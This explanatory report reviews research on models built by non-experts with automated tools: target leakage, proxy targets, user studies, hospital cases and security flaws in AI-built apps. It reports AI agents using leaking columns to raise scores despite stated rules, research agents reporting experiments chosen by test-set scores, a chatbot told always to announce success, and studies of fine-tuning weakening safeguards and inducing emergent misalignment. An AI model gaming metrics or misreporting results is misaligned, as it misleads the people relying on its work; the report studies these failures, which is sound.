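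The researchers then gave the task to agents built on larger commercial models, which could inspect the data by running code before choosing a design. In the basic condition, the researchers told the agents to maximise AUC but not when the hospital would make the prediction. The other conditions added a sentence saying that the prediction happens at admission and must use no later data, then a warning that a checker would audit for leakage, and finally feedback from that checker and a chance to make repairs. The table shows how many runs in ten used a leaking column.

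| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prediction time stated | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Time stated, plus a warning of an audit | 5 | 0 | Not run | Not run |
| Checker's feedback, with repairs | 0 | 0 | Not run | Not run |

A one-sentence rule was enough to prevent leakage in September but was unreliable in August, when DeepSeek V3 nearly always ignored it. This doesn't show that newer models are better at following the rule, because the interface and the agents' step limit also changed, and the researchers no longer have the full logs of the August runs. They also raised DeepSeek's step limit after a first September batch in which seven of the ten unconstrained runs gave no usable answer. Ten runs without leakage are compatible with a true leakage rate as high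 as 31%.

One model, Claude Fable 5.1, used no leaking column in three unconstrained runs or in three with the prediction time stated. It confirmed that the leaking columns raised the AUC, then left them out because a hospital would not have them at admission. These runs used a different interface, and an earlier Claude model had leaked in all four of its runs on another version of the task, so the results show that a model can avoid the leak but can't be used to estimate how often.

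A customer who asks an agent to "predict which patients will die" has in effect set the unconstrained condition, because the request doesn't say when the hospital will use the prediction. The customer knows when, so a platform provider could ask on the opening screen and add the answer to the agent's instructions. This wouldn't help an ordinary automated model builder, which searches for the best score and takes no written instructions. That tool would need a list of the columns available when the prediction is used.

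A user who looked only at AUC could easily miss the problem, because a good model would seem only somewhat better. Bao and colleagues repeated the test on a real American database of 430,731 hospital admissions, in which 2% of patients died. The leaking columns raised the AUC by only 0.07, but they raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients actually die, by 0.38. AUC moves less because nearly all the pairs it counts involve a survivor who is easy to rank.

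The researchers also compared ways of catching the leak. A filter with a list of forbidden column names caught it in all ten runs, but in none when they gave the columns neutral names or names that sounded like admission data. Their own check assigns each column the time its value becomes available and rejects those available only after the moment of prediction. If an agent combines columns into a new one, such as a risk score, the new column counts as available only when all its ingredients are, and it is rejected if its ingredients aren't stated. This check caught the leak in all ten runs under every naming scheme and made no errors on 90 test cases. Dropping the rejected columns and retraining was enough to remove the leak, without help from a language model.

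Column names still affect whether the agents themselves avoid leakage. In a small test with one local model, the agent avoided the leaking columns in two of five runs when the columns had their real names, and in none of the five usable runs when they were renamed. An agent is therefore less likely to notice a problem in a non-expert's spreadsheet full of headings like "f_07" or "misc2".

The check by origin and timing works in *LeakBench* because the researchers supplied the times, which they knew by construction in the artificial data and worked out from the meaning of each field in the real data. No independent clinicians have yet confirmed those labels or the benchmark's rules, so the perfect result on 90 cases shows only that the check applies its rules consistently. The check also relies on what people declare about each column, so it would miss a sales manager's honest mistake about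 the "stage" column. It does not cover errors in the target or leaks that arise inside an agent's own data-cleaning code.

Agents can also make the selection mistakes that Roth measured. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that run whole research projects, from the idea to the written paper. To check whether the systems used test data during training, the researchers flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test cases, so that a model trained without those data should expect at most 80% or 70% accuracy. Neither system did. But both had access to the test results when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak.

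Such choices are hard to see from outside. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find flaws of this kind. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code. On a commercial platform, the provider holds the logs, while the deployer usually sees a summary and a score.

### Fine-tuning and a chat model's safeguards

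Customising a chat model, even in harmless ways, may weaken the protections its developer built in, because fine-tuning adjusts the same internal numbers that hold the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by fine-tuning two chat models on ordinary collections of questions and helpful answers. Given a fixed set of harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 5% harmfully before fine-tuning and about 30% afterwards. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current ones.

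Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested training data that a customer might upload without realising anything was wrong with it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, which the original model did not do. Fine-tuning on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a security class.

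Someone who cannot read code could easily supply such examples from a company's own files. A filter that scans uploads for harmful content would find nothing in the question-and-answer data, and would flag the code only if it could recognise security flaws. The more direct check is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. A platform provider can run that test automatically for every customer, but a small business that has fine-tuned a model to answer questions about its products will usually test it only on such questions.

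## Experiments and interviews with non-experts

Many automatic leakage checks warn the user, who then has to decide whether to drop a column. How well this works depends on what people without training understand about the model they are building. Researchers have studied that understanding in a few small experiments and several sets of interviews.

### Describing the task in words

*CoAutoML* (Starkova and Howley, 2026) recruited 16 self-described novices, 13 of whom had little or no coding experience. Each received a prepared task, such as predicting house prices, and filled in a short form asking for the information an existing text-driven model builder needs before it can start: the input data, output, objective, evaluation metric and files.

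None of the 16 participants named a correct metric. For house prices, the expected answer was root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error. One participant proposed "a difference of how close it is to an expected average", which roughly describes an average error but isn't something the software could use. The sample is small, but zero out of 16 would be very unlikely if more than about a fifth of similar people knew the answer.

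The descriptions of inputs and outputs were also mostly too vague to use. The output should have been the price of each house. One participant wondered whether it was a number or a prediction of "how good the investment would be", and another wrote that the task was to predict the price or the viability of the investment, but wasn't sure. A table of house prices doesn't record whether a house is a good investment. Both participants had come close to the problem of proxy labels without prompting, and an interface could have responded to their uncertainty by asking what they wanted the prediction for.

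Starkova and Howley conclude that novices cannot use existing automated model builders. The form they used supports only the narrower claim that novices cannot write the specification this kind of tool requires. Many model builders need little more than a table and a target column, which was enough for everyone who tried the prototype by Thys and colleagues.

### What self-taught builders rely on

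An older study, *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018), explains some of these difficulties. The researchers surveyed 98 people who were building models without a degree in machine learning, artificial intelligence, statistics or mathematics. They also interviewed 14 such people and 10 consultants whom non-experts had hired. The interviewees' projects included a chatbot for questions about HR policy and a model for estimating insurance risk.

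Many of the builders judged models only by percentage accuracy, and as a result some flawed or even invalid models went into use. Most builders had started with a dataset rather than a clear goal, so they could easily end up predicting whatever the dataset happened to contain. They tried the algorithms their tool offered until the accuracy was good enough, and if it never was, they changed the goal.

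The interviewees' main remedy for a weak model was more data, according to Starkova and Howley's summary of the study, and none of them tried to rework the input columns. More data would not have helped the lender with the collections-call column.

None of the 14 interviewees expressed doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. One survey respondent wrote, "I don't understand the frustrations yet."

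Most of these builders knew their subject. They could explain how people collected the data and what flaws it might have, and those who worked with consultants stopped the consultants from manipulating the data in ways that made no sense. Finding target leakage requires this knowledge, but someone who looks only at accuracy has no reason to apply it.

The people in the study were more technical than many of today's platform users. Most were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program at all. Yang and colleagues found respondents through mailing lists and Reddit boards for machine-learning hobbyists, and their first interviewees through contacts at four machine-learning services. People who had tried once and given up were probably less likely to take part. The study therefore shows how a bad model can end up in use, but it does not estimate how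 often this happens.

### Writing test cases first

Yang and colleagues noticed that non-experts think of a model as something that turns inputs into outputs, so they proposed a design in which the user writes examples of inputs and expected outputs before training begins. Starkova and Howley built a working version of it.

In their example, a farmer uploads a table of past harvests. A chatbot drafts a few statements about the important columns, and he corrects them. He then enters at least two test cases by hand, such as urea fertiliser and a nitrogen level of 85, with an expected yield of 3.6. The software infers the target, the inputs and a suitable metric from these cases, and restates the goal in plain words for him to confirm. After training, it shows the model's prediction of 3.58 next to the 3.6 he expected.

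The 16 novices tried this interface after filling in the form. Half had a first model within ten minutes of uploading the data, and few needed help. A software error kept one person from finishing. Another chose a numerical exam score as the target instead of the letter grade the task required, and the confirmation step didn't prevent the mistake. That participant was one of the three with more coding experience.

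Starkova and Howley recorded the models' scores but did not treat them as a measure of quality. The models trained on Iris, a classic teaching dataset, classified every flower correctly, while those for student grades got 39% right. It is hard to say how bad that is without a comparison, such as the score from always guessing the most common grade. In the Californian housing task, the average error was $1.47 million, more than a typical house there costs. They did not test whether participants could tell a good model from a bad one, or plant any leaking columns for them to find.

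The study did measure thoroughly how people felt. On a scale up to 7, the median rating was 6 for confidence in doing machine-learning tasks alone with the tool, but only 3 for awareness of how the AI had analysed the data. The study had no earlier confidence rating and no second tool for comparison, so these figures don't show how much difference the interface made.

The chatbot's wording may also have raised users' confidence. Starkova and Howley instructed it to announce at the end that the system was ready and could now do what the user wanted, and never to say "Error occurred". A user whose model got 39% of grades right would therefore receive the same announcement as one whose model got them all right.

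The test cases had mixed results. One participant said the evaluation metrics "didn't really mean anything" until the expected and predicted values appeared side by side. A few others thought the cases were the training data, and one of them worried that the model would not be trustworthy without many more. Very few participants wrote more than the required two test cases. On a yes/no question, a model that guesses at random would match both cases a quarter of the time.

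The chatbot asked for two or three observations from the uploaded data, but test cases copied from that data may not expose leakage. A lender who copies an old defaulted loan will also copy the date of the collections call, so the model will look right. If the lender instead describes a risky applicant who came in this morning, the call date has to stay blank, and the model will probably rate that person as fairly safe. The lender could then see that something was wrong without knowing what leakage is. The chatbot could prompt for such cases by asking for "a new case, as it would look on the day you need the prediction", but the study did not try this.

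### Guidance for beginners

Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, planted leaks in a public stroke dataset. They added a column for whether each patient was alive three months after the stroke, which was blank for everyone who had not had one. They also arranged the data so that a missing body-mass index always meant a stroke, and added 100 copies of existing rows.

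The 18 participants, mostly students in technical subjects, had an average of 1.5 years' experience with machine learning. They first spent about half an hour planning a stroke-prediction model with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then had a tutorial on mlguide, a guide that takes the user's description of a problem and ranks the methods that suit each step, with evidence from the research literature. After the tutorial, they had 25 minutes to revise their plans.

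The average score for choosing the right steps and putting them in order rose from 5.67 to 7.78 out of 22, with two points available for each of 11 required steps. Scores did not improve significantly on a quiz about specific choices, such as which faults the table contained, how to split it and which metric to use. Confidence barely changed. The more experienced participants gained the most from the guide, so it may do least for inexperienced deployers, the group platform providers most need it to help.

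Everyone used mlguide second, so some of the gain may come from spending another half-hour on the same task. The quiz result is also weak evidence that the guide doesn't help. Detjen and colleagues calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect a small effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but a standard paired test needs about 90 people for that. With 18 people, the test would reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. They also don't report how many people spotted the survival column, which would be the best evidence about leakage.

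In a second experiment, the same people tried a visual no-code tool and a programming notebook. They found the no-code tool more stimulating but no less work, and they were about equally willing to use either. The no-code tool first splits the table into training and test rows to guard against leakage, but this would not remove the survival column. The experiment measured the participants' experience of the tools, not the quality of their models.

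### Users at work

People who use automated model builders in their jobs often check the results another way. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 such users between May and July 2022. One, at a finance company, compared the platform's credit scores with those from an older model and took a large gap as a sign of trouble. Another had used a platform that reported only precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and knew that other measures were missing.

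These checks would be hard for a first-time builder, who has no older model and may not know which measures to look for. All 19 participants had at least two years of machine-learning experience, and most were engineers or researchers. The study is better evidence of how competent users make up for a platform's gaps than of how novices behave.

The users disagreed about who should take responsibility for private data. A marketing manager said the platform and the company should settle it in a legal agreement before the company starts. Someone at a start-up preferred a large cloud company because the start-up could not afford its own security team. A researcher in healthcare would keep private data off the cloud altogether.

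For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 analysts and managers in organisations of many sizes. Only eight were actively using automated model builders, while the rest were experimenting with them or knew about them. The participants wanted people to oversee the models, but oversight reduced the speed that made automation attractive. They also believed the technology was widening the knowledge gap between colleagues with different expertise, such as data scientists and business analysts.

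Charts of what the software has done are one way to help people oversee it. *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for understanding and validating automatically built models. But many of the people Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed made little use of charts, because good ones took too long to create and often brought limited benefit. Both researchers worked for Tableau, which sells charting software, so they had no obvious reason to play down the value of charts. Starkova and Howley's participants also spent little time on a tab with technical details unless prompted, and several found it confusing or intimidating. Participants with some technical background valued it. Detailed explanations may therefore help people with technical knowledge more than non-experts, who have a greater need for them.

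Getting users more involved doesn't reliably make their trust more accurate either. The consultants in the 2018 study thought that clients trusted a model more when they had helped build it. But Crisan and Fiore-Gartland cite an experiment in which working with a model made people less confident in it, even when their input had made it more accurate. If a platform provider relies on users to notice when a model feels wrong, they could trust a faulty model or doubt a sound one.

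The interviews in both workplace studies and those with the self-taught builders took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The products have changed much since then, so complaints about missing metrics or poor charts may no longer apply. The evidence about people's understanding is less dated, since in 2026 Starkova and Howley still found no novice who could name a suitable metric.

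### Professionals also choose easier targets

In interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare between September and December 2023, *Measurement as Bricolage* found that professionals also adjust their targets. This gives reason to doubt that more training would solve the problem of badly chosen targets.

One data scientist wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes and began with heart disease. It was hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely related to the blood markers already in the data. That made prediction easier, but the inputs were now so close to the definition of the target that it was unclear whether the model had found anything new. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

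Others had firmer rules for performance scores than for whether a target measured the right thing. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the cut-off for going ahead with a project. The self-taught builders who changed their goal when accuracy was too low did something similar.

The professionals had ways of catching mistakes that the self-taught builders seldom described. One data scientist was developing a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and the first version predicted test results well. The data scientist then asked where the data had come from and realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in. The team found no workable fix and abandoned the project.

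Another compared the share of patients with a disease in the records with the share expected from medical knowledge. A platform could ask any user a similar question. The phone company's manager, for example, could estimate how many customers are unhappy before choosing a target. If the manager says about a quarter, but only 10% of the rows in the target column are cancellations, the software can point out the mismatch. This would not catch every bad target, because two different groups of customers can be the same size.

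The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and mostly described their own past projects. Fifteen such accounts can show that trained people choose easier targets and how they justify it, but not how much less often they do so than novices.

### How to test a warning

None of these studies showed people a leakage warning and recorded whether they dropped the column. This gap matters because DataRobot and Driverless AI offer only a warning for some suspicious columns. If most people ignore the warning, it gives them little protection, but the platform provider can still say it warned them.

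Interviews are a poor way to fill the gap, since people may not remember a warning they clicked past. Laboratory tasks remove the one advantage that non-experts have, which is knowing their own data. A sales manager who uploads the firm's own deals knows when each column was filled in, but a student who receives a table of Californian houses doesn't. Laboratory tasks can also make leaks too easy to find, since a column named for survival after a stroke is a more obvious leak than one called "stage".

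A better test would use people who know the records, such as sales staff working with a table from their own firm. The researchers would include a leaking column and show the warning to a random half of the participants. If 30% of people dropped the column without a warning and 60% dropped it with one, detecting the difference reliably would take about 42 people in each group, which is more than any of the experiments here had in total. That would be a small trial for a platform provider with thousands of customers, and the provider could compare several wordings of the warning at once.

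Training could be tested the same way, by giving a random half of new users a ten-minute lesson and checking their choices a month later on a different table. Both trials should include some false alarms about legitimate columns, such as the phone company's record of requests to move a number. Otherwise, a user who deletes every flagged column would score as well as an expert.

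## Field studies of prediction systems in use

Some of the strongest evidence on how prediction systems behave after launch comes from American hospitals, which keep detailed records of what happens to each patient. Researchers have used those records to check two widely sold products. Experts at software companies built both, and hospital managers, doctors and nurses ran them, but a customer of an automated model builder could easily make the same errors.

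### A health score that predicted cost

Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product using its inputs, scores and prediction target, which vendors normally keep private.

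"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its care management programme. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

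At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the model was trained to predict cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rate Black patients as healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

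A held-out test would have missed this problem, even with separate results for each race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found the problem only because the hospital also had records of patients' health.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" measured the size of the bias by simulating a fairer selection of patients. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model would reach this ideal, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance.

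In a second experiment, which gives a more practical estimate, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different targets, then looked at the top 3% of scores among patients kept out of training.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
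| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target, but not the training method, nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. A buyer who chose whichever of the three models best predicted total cost would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

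Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They began working together, unpaid, to develop a better target for a future version of the product. The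 teams measured the reduction on past records, so it does not show how many more Black patients received care.

The manufacturer chose what the model predicted and the hospitals chose how to use the score, so either could have caught the mismatch between the prediction and its use. Hospitals had laboratory results, which insurance claims lack. But the manufacturer also knew what customers wanted, because the software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. It had enough data to find the bias, and one analysis would have protected every customer. The provider of a general-purpose model builder could not easily have done the same, because it does not know what each model is for.

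Predicting cost was common across the industry. The programme aimed partly to reduce spending, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used products by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on that comparison would have had no warning of the problem.

### Sepsis alerts and doctors' orders

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

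Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Only 12% of alerted patients had sepsis during their stay, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model also missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

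Singh blamed two choices Epic made in defining the target. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when they would recognise them.

The 2018 model also used antibiotics as an input. Antibiotic orders are already in the record when the model updates its score, so they pass the simple timing test for leakage. But a doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection and gains little from the alert. The high blood pressure model that used blood-pressure drugs had the same weakness.

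In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time excluding more of the predictions made late in a patient's illness.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
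| Before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model did no better than guessing in the period when an alert could have given them new information.

Antibiotics do not explain the whole fall, because early prediction is harder for any model, partly because less information is available. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two points. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model. Reliance on doctors' actions may account for the difference, but the comparison cannot separate the causes exactly.

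MedCity News (2021) reported that Epic said the Michigan researchers had not done the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, and that administrators could see its full formula and inputs. A hospital could therefore have found antibiotics among the inputs. To recognise the problem, someone there would have had to ask whether doctors still needed the alert after ordering them.

Many organisations buy models because they lack the staff and data to build their own. Liu and colleagues point out that these buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because the vendor developed the model on a different population or in a different setting.

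The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. This was early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when an unusual mix of patients may have raised the number of alerts. Staff complaints can help reveal false alarms but are much less likely to reveal missed cases, because a missed case produces no alert.

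An early warning system can help if the hospital organises its response well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard sepsis care, either alone or with an early warning system that alerted both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A hospital needs a trial like this to learn whether acting on the alerts helps patients.

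### What Epic changed

Epic released a new model in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the 2022 model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the 2018 model on the same visits. The new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, a test the 2018 model had failed in Michigan.

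False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to find 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure, 13%. The figure in Singh's study was about the same, but the old model in that study found only a third of cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

The score threshold that identified 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. All four health systems had adapted the model to their own past patients, so the study does not show how it performs for a hospital that skips this step.

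The researchers' definition of sepsis also requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition, and untreated cases don't count. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched models, which suggests the new alerts did not greatly change who met the definition.

Customers get these improvements only if they switch. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the 2022 model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues write that health systems often introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Regulators have begun to assess some competing products. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, which originated at Johns Hopkins, according to STAT's *In the battle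 of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

### How Meta checks its proxies

Researchers uncovered both hospital cases by comparing a recorded stand-in with something closer to the outcome that mattered. Meta has built free software for making such comparisons before relying on the stand-in. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of checks, which the phone company could use to compare its cancellations with a satisfaction survey.

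| Level | Question | The phone company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with a known true outcome resemble the rest? | Are the customers who answered the survey like those who didn't? |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the true outcome case by case? | Are the customers who cancelled the ones who were unhappy? |
| Estimate | Does the proxy lead to the same overall conclusion? | Do cancellations and survey answers agree on whether a price rise upset people? |
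| Domain | Does the match hold in other periods or places? | Will it hold next year, or in another country? |

The software chooses a correction to suit the problem. If the surveyed customers differ from the rest, it can give more weight to under-represented groups. If the proxy is consistently too high, it can subtract the average error. It cannot fix a proxy that ranks cases badly, so the company then has to find another proxy or retrain the model behind it. Darmon and colleagues prove that a standard correction makes estimates less accurate when the proxy was already good enough, so the checks have to come before any correction.

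Meta describes six uses in detail. Staff adopted a proxy in four of them, which together cover about 7,500 experiments a year. They rejected every candidate in the other two, which stopped Meta from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. These are the company's accounts of its own tool, but they suggest that a large firm with many specialists also proposes bad proxies and needs the comparison to identify them.

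The checks need past cases where the company knows both the proxy and the true outcome. Meta had 22 experiments to compare for one proxy of a long-term outcome. For a scam-detection model, it needed people to label content by hand, which is slow, and the labelled content differed too much from the rest for reweighting to fully correct. Someone also has to understand the statistical tests well enough to act on them.

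A small firm could still afford a simple version of the unit-level check. At company B in the earlier example, 250 of the 1,000 customers were unhappy, and only 50 of those cancelled. Suppose the company surveys 200 customers at random, including some who have left, and all of them reply. It should find about 50 unhappy customers, of whom about 10, or 20%, cancelled. The margin of error on that percentage is wide, from about 11% to 33%, but even at 33%, cancellations would miss most unhappy customers. The manager would need only a survey and a count, but would have to know that the comparison was worth making.

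### Why models built by non-experts are hard to study

Few field studies examine models built by non-experts. The hospital researchers could start from a single product that many hospitals used, but a lender's model exists in one customer's account on a platform, and researchers have no general register of such models to sample from. The platform provider knows which customers have deployed a model, but the data belong to the customers and may be confidential.

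Access to data is another obstacle. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the software's inputs, scores and target as well as the patients' medical records, and they could publish only an artificial version of the data. A lender has little reason to give outsiders similar data, especially if they might find that the lender has been turning away good customers.

Many businesses also never record the outcomes their models predict. Hospitals learn whether a patient developed sepsis because they treat the patient, but a firm that uses a model to rank sales leads may never call the low-ranked ones, so it can't learn whether they would have bought.

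Among the recent studies, the validation by Wong and colleagues comes closest to an exception. Each of the four health systems trained a vendor's model further on its own records, much as a platform's customer might, and the researchers then measured the results on later patients. Although these were large organisations with data specialists, the AUC still differed by 0.10 between sites that had used the same product and the same kind of local training. Customers without specialists might see wider differences, but the study does not show how much wider.

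A firm that wants to know whether its model helps anyone needs a comparison group as well as evidence that the model is accurate in use. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, an observational study of a system that warns schools about students likely to drop out found weak or no effects. In an earlier experiment with job centres, caseworkers largely ignored the software's recommendations.

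A platform provider could fill some of the gap without giving outsiders access to private records. It could store every live prediction, ask the deployer for a file of outcomes some months later, and show the new AUC beside the original test score. In 95% of samples of 100 finished loans with 10 defaults, the lender's leaking model would have an AUC between about 0.31 and 0.69, so even a small lender would see a clear drop from 0.80. Loans can take years to finish, so the check would work sooner for sales leads or cancellations. It would not have exposed the flaw in the hospitals' cost score, which predicted costs well.

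## Audits of apps, chatbots and agents set up by non-experts

Anyone can visit a published app or chatbot, unlike a lender's prediction model in a private account, so researchers and security companies have examined thousands of apps and chatbots without the owners' help. Their headline figures range from nine in ten apps with a security flaw to about one in two hundred showing sensitive company data, mainly because the studies counted different things.

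### How a login page can leave the data open

Broken access control means a system lets people read or change data they have no right to, as the tennis club's booking app does with its membership list. In many apps built with Lovable, the problem comes from how the app accesses its database.

When someone opens the club's page, their browser downloads the app's code, which fetches data directly from an online database. Each request includes a key that identifies the app. Every visitor's browser receives this key, and the designers never meant it to be secret. When a member logs in, the browser also sends proof of who they are. The login page controls only what the browser displays, so the database itself has to restrict what each person can see.

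It does this with row-level security, a set of rules attached to each table that the database applies to every request. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives a typical rule for a table of user profiles, which returns a row only if its user ID matches that of the person logged in. If the table has no such rules, a stranger can copy the key from the page's code and ask for every row. Suppose the club has 300 members and anyone can register for an account:

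| Who asks for the whole members table | No row-level rules | Rule: any logged-in user may read | Rule: users may read their own row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with no account | 300 rows | 0 rows | 0 rows |
| Stranger who registers | 300 rows | 300 rows | 1 row |
| Member | 300 rows | 300 rows | 1 row |

The secretary tests by booking a court, which works under all three settings. The strictest rule may seem like a fault, because if the calendar shows who has booked each court, it will hide other members' names. The secretary will probably ask the AI to bring them back, and the easiest way to do that is to loosen the rule.

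*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) dates the discovery of this weakness in Lovable's apps to March 20, 2025. Attackers could also write to some of the databases (Palmer, 2025, *CVE-2025-48757*). Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* reports that Palmer first found the weakness in a site that built web pages from LinkedIn data, then scanned more widely and found 303 unprotected endpoints (addresses where an app accepts requests) in 170 projects. The public register of software flaws rates the weakness 9.3 out of 10 for severity and records Lovable's objection that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data (entry reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

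### Two hundred live applications

Palmer's scan looked for one weakness, but Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for every kind they could find. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces left by Lovable or by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. From 74,800 projects, they kept those of reasonable size and documentation in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines. That left 9,041 open-source applications, including 8,695 web apps. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 984 web apps that were live on the internet.

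Two AI coding agents, each using two different sets of security instructions, read the code of every application and raised 11,150 alerts. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless request on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers checked each of these separately and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

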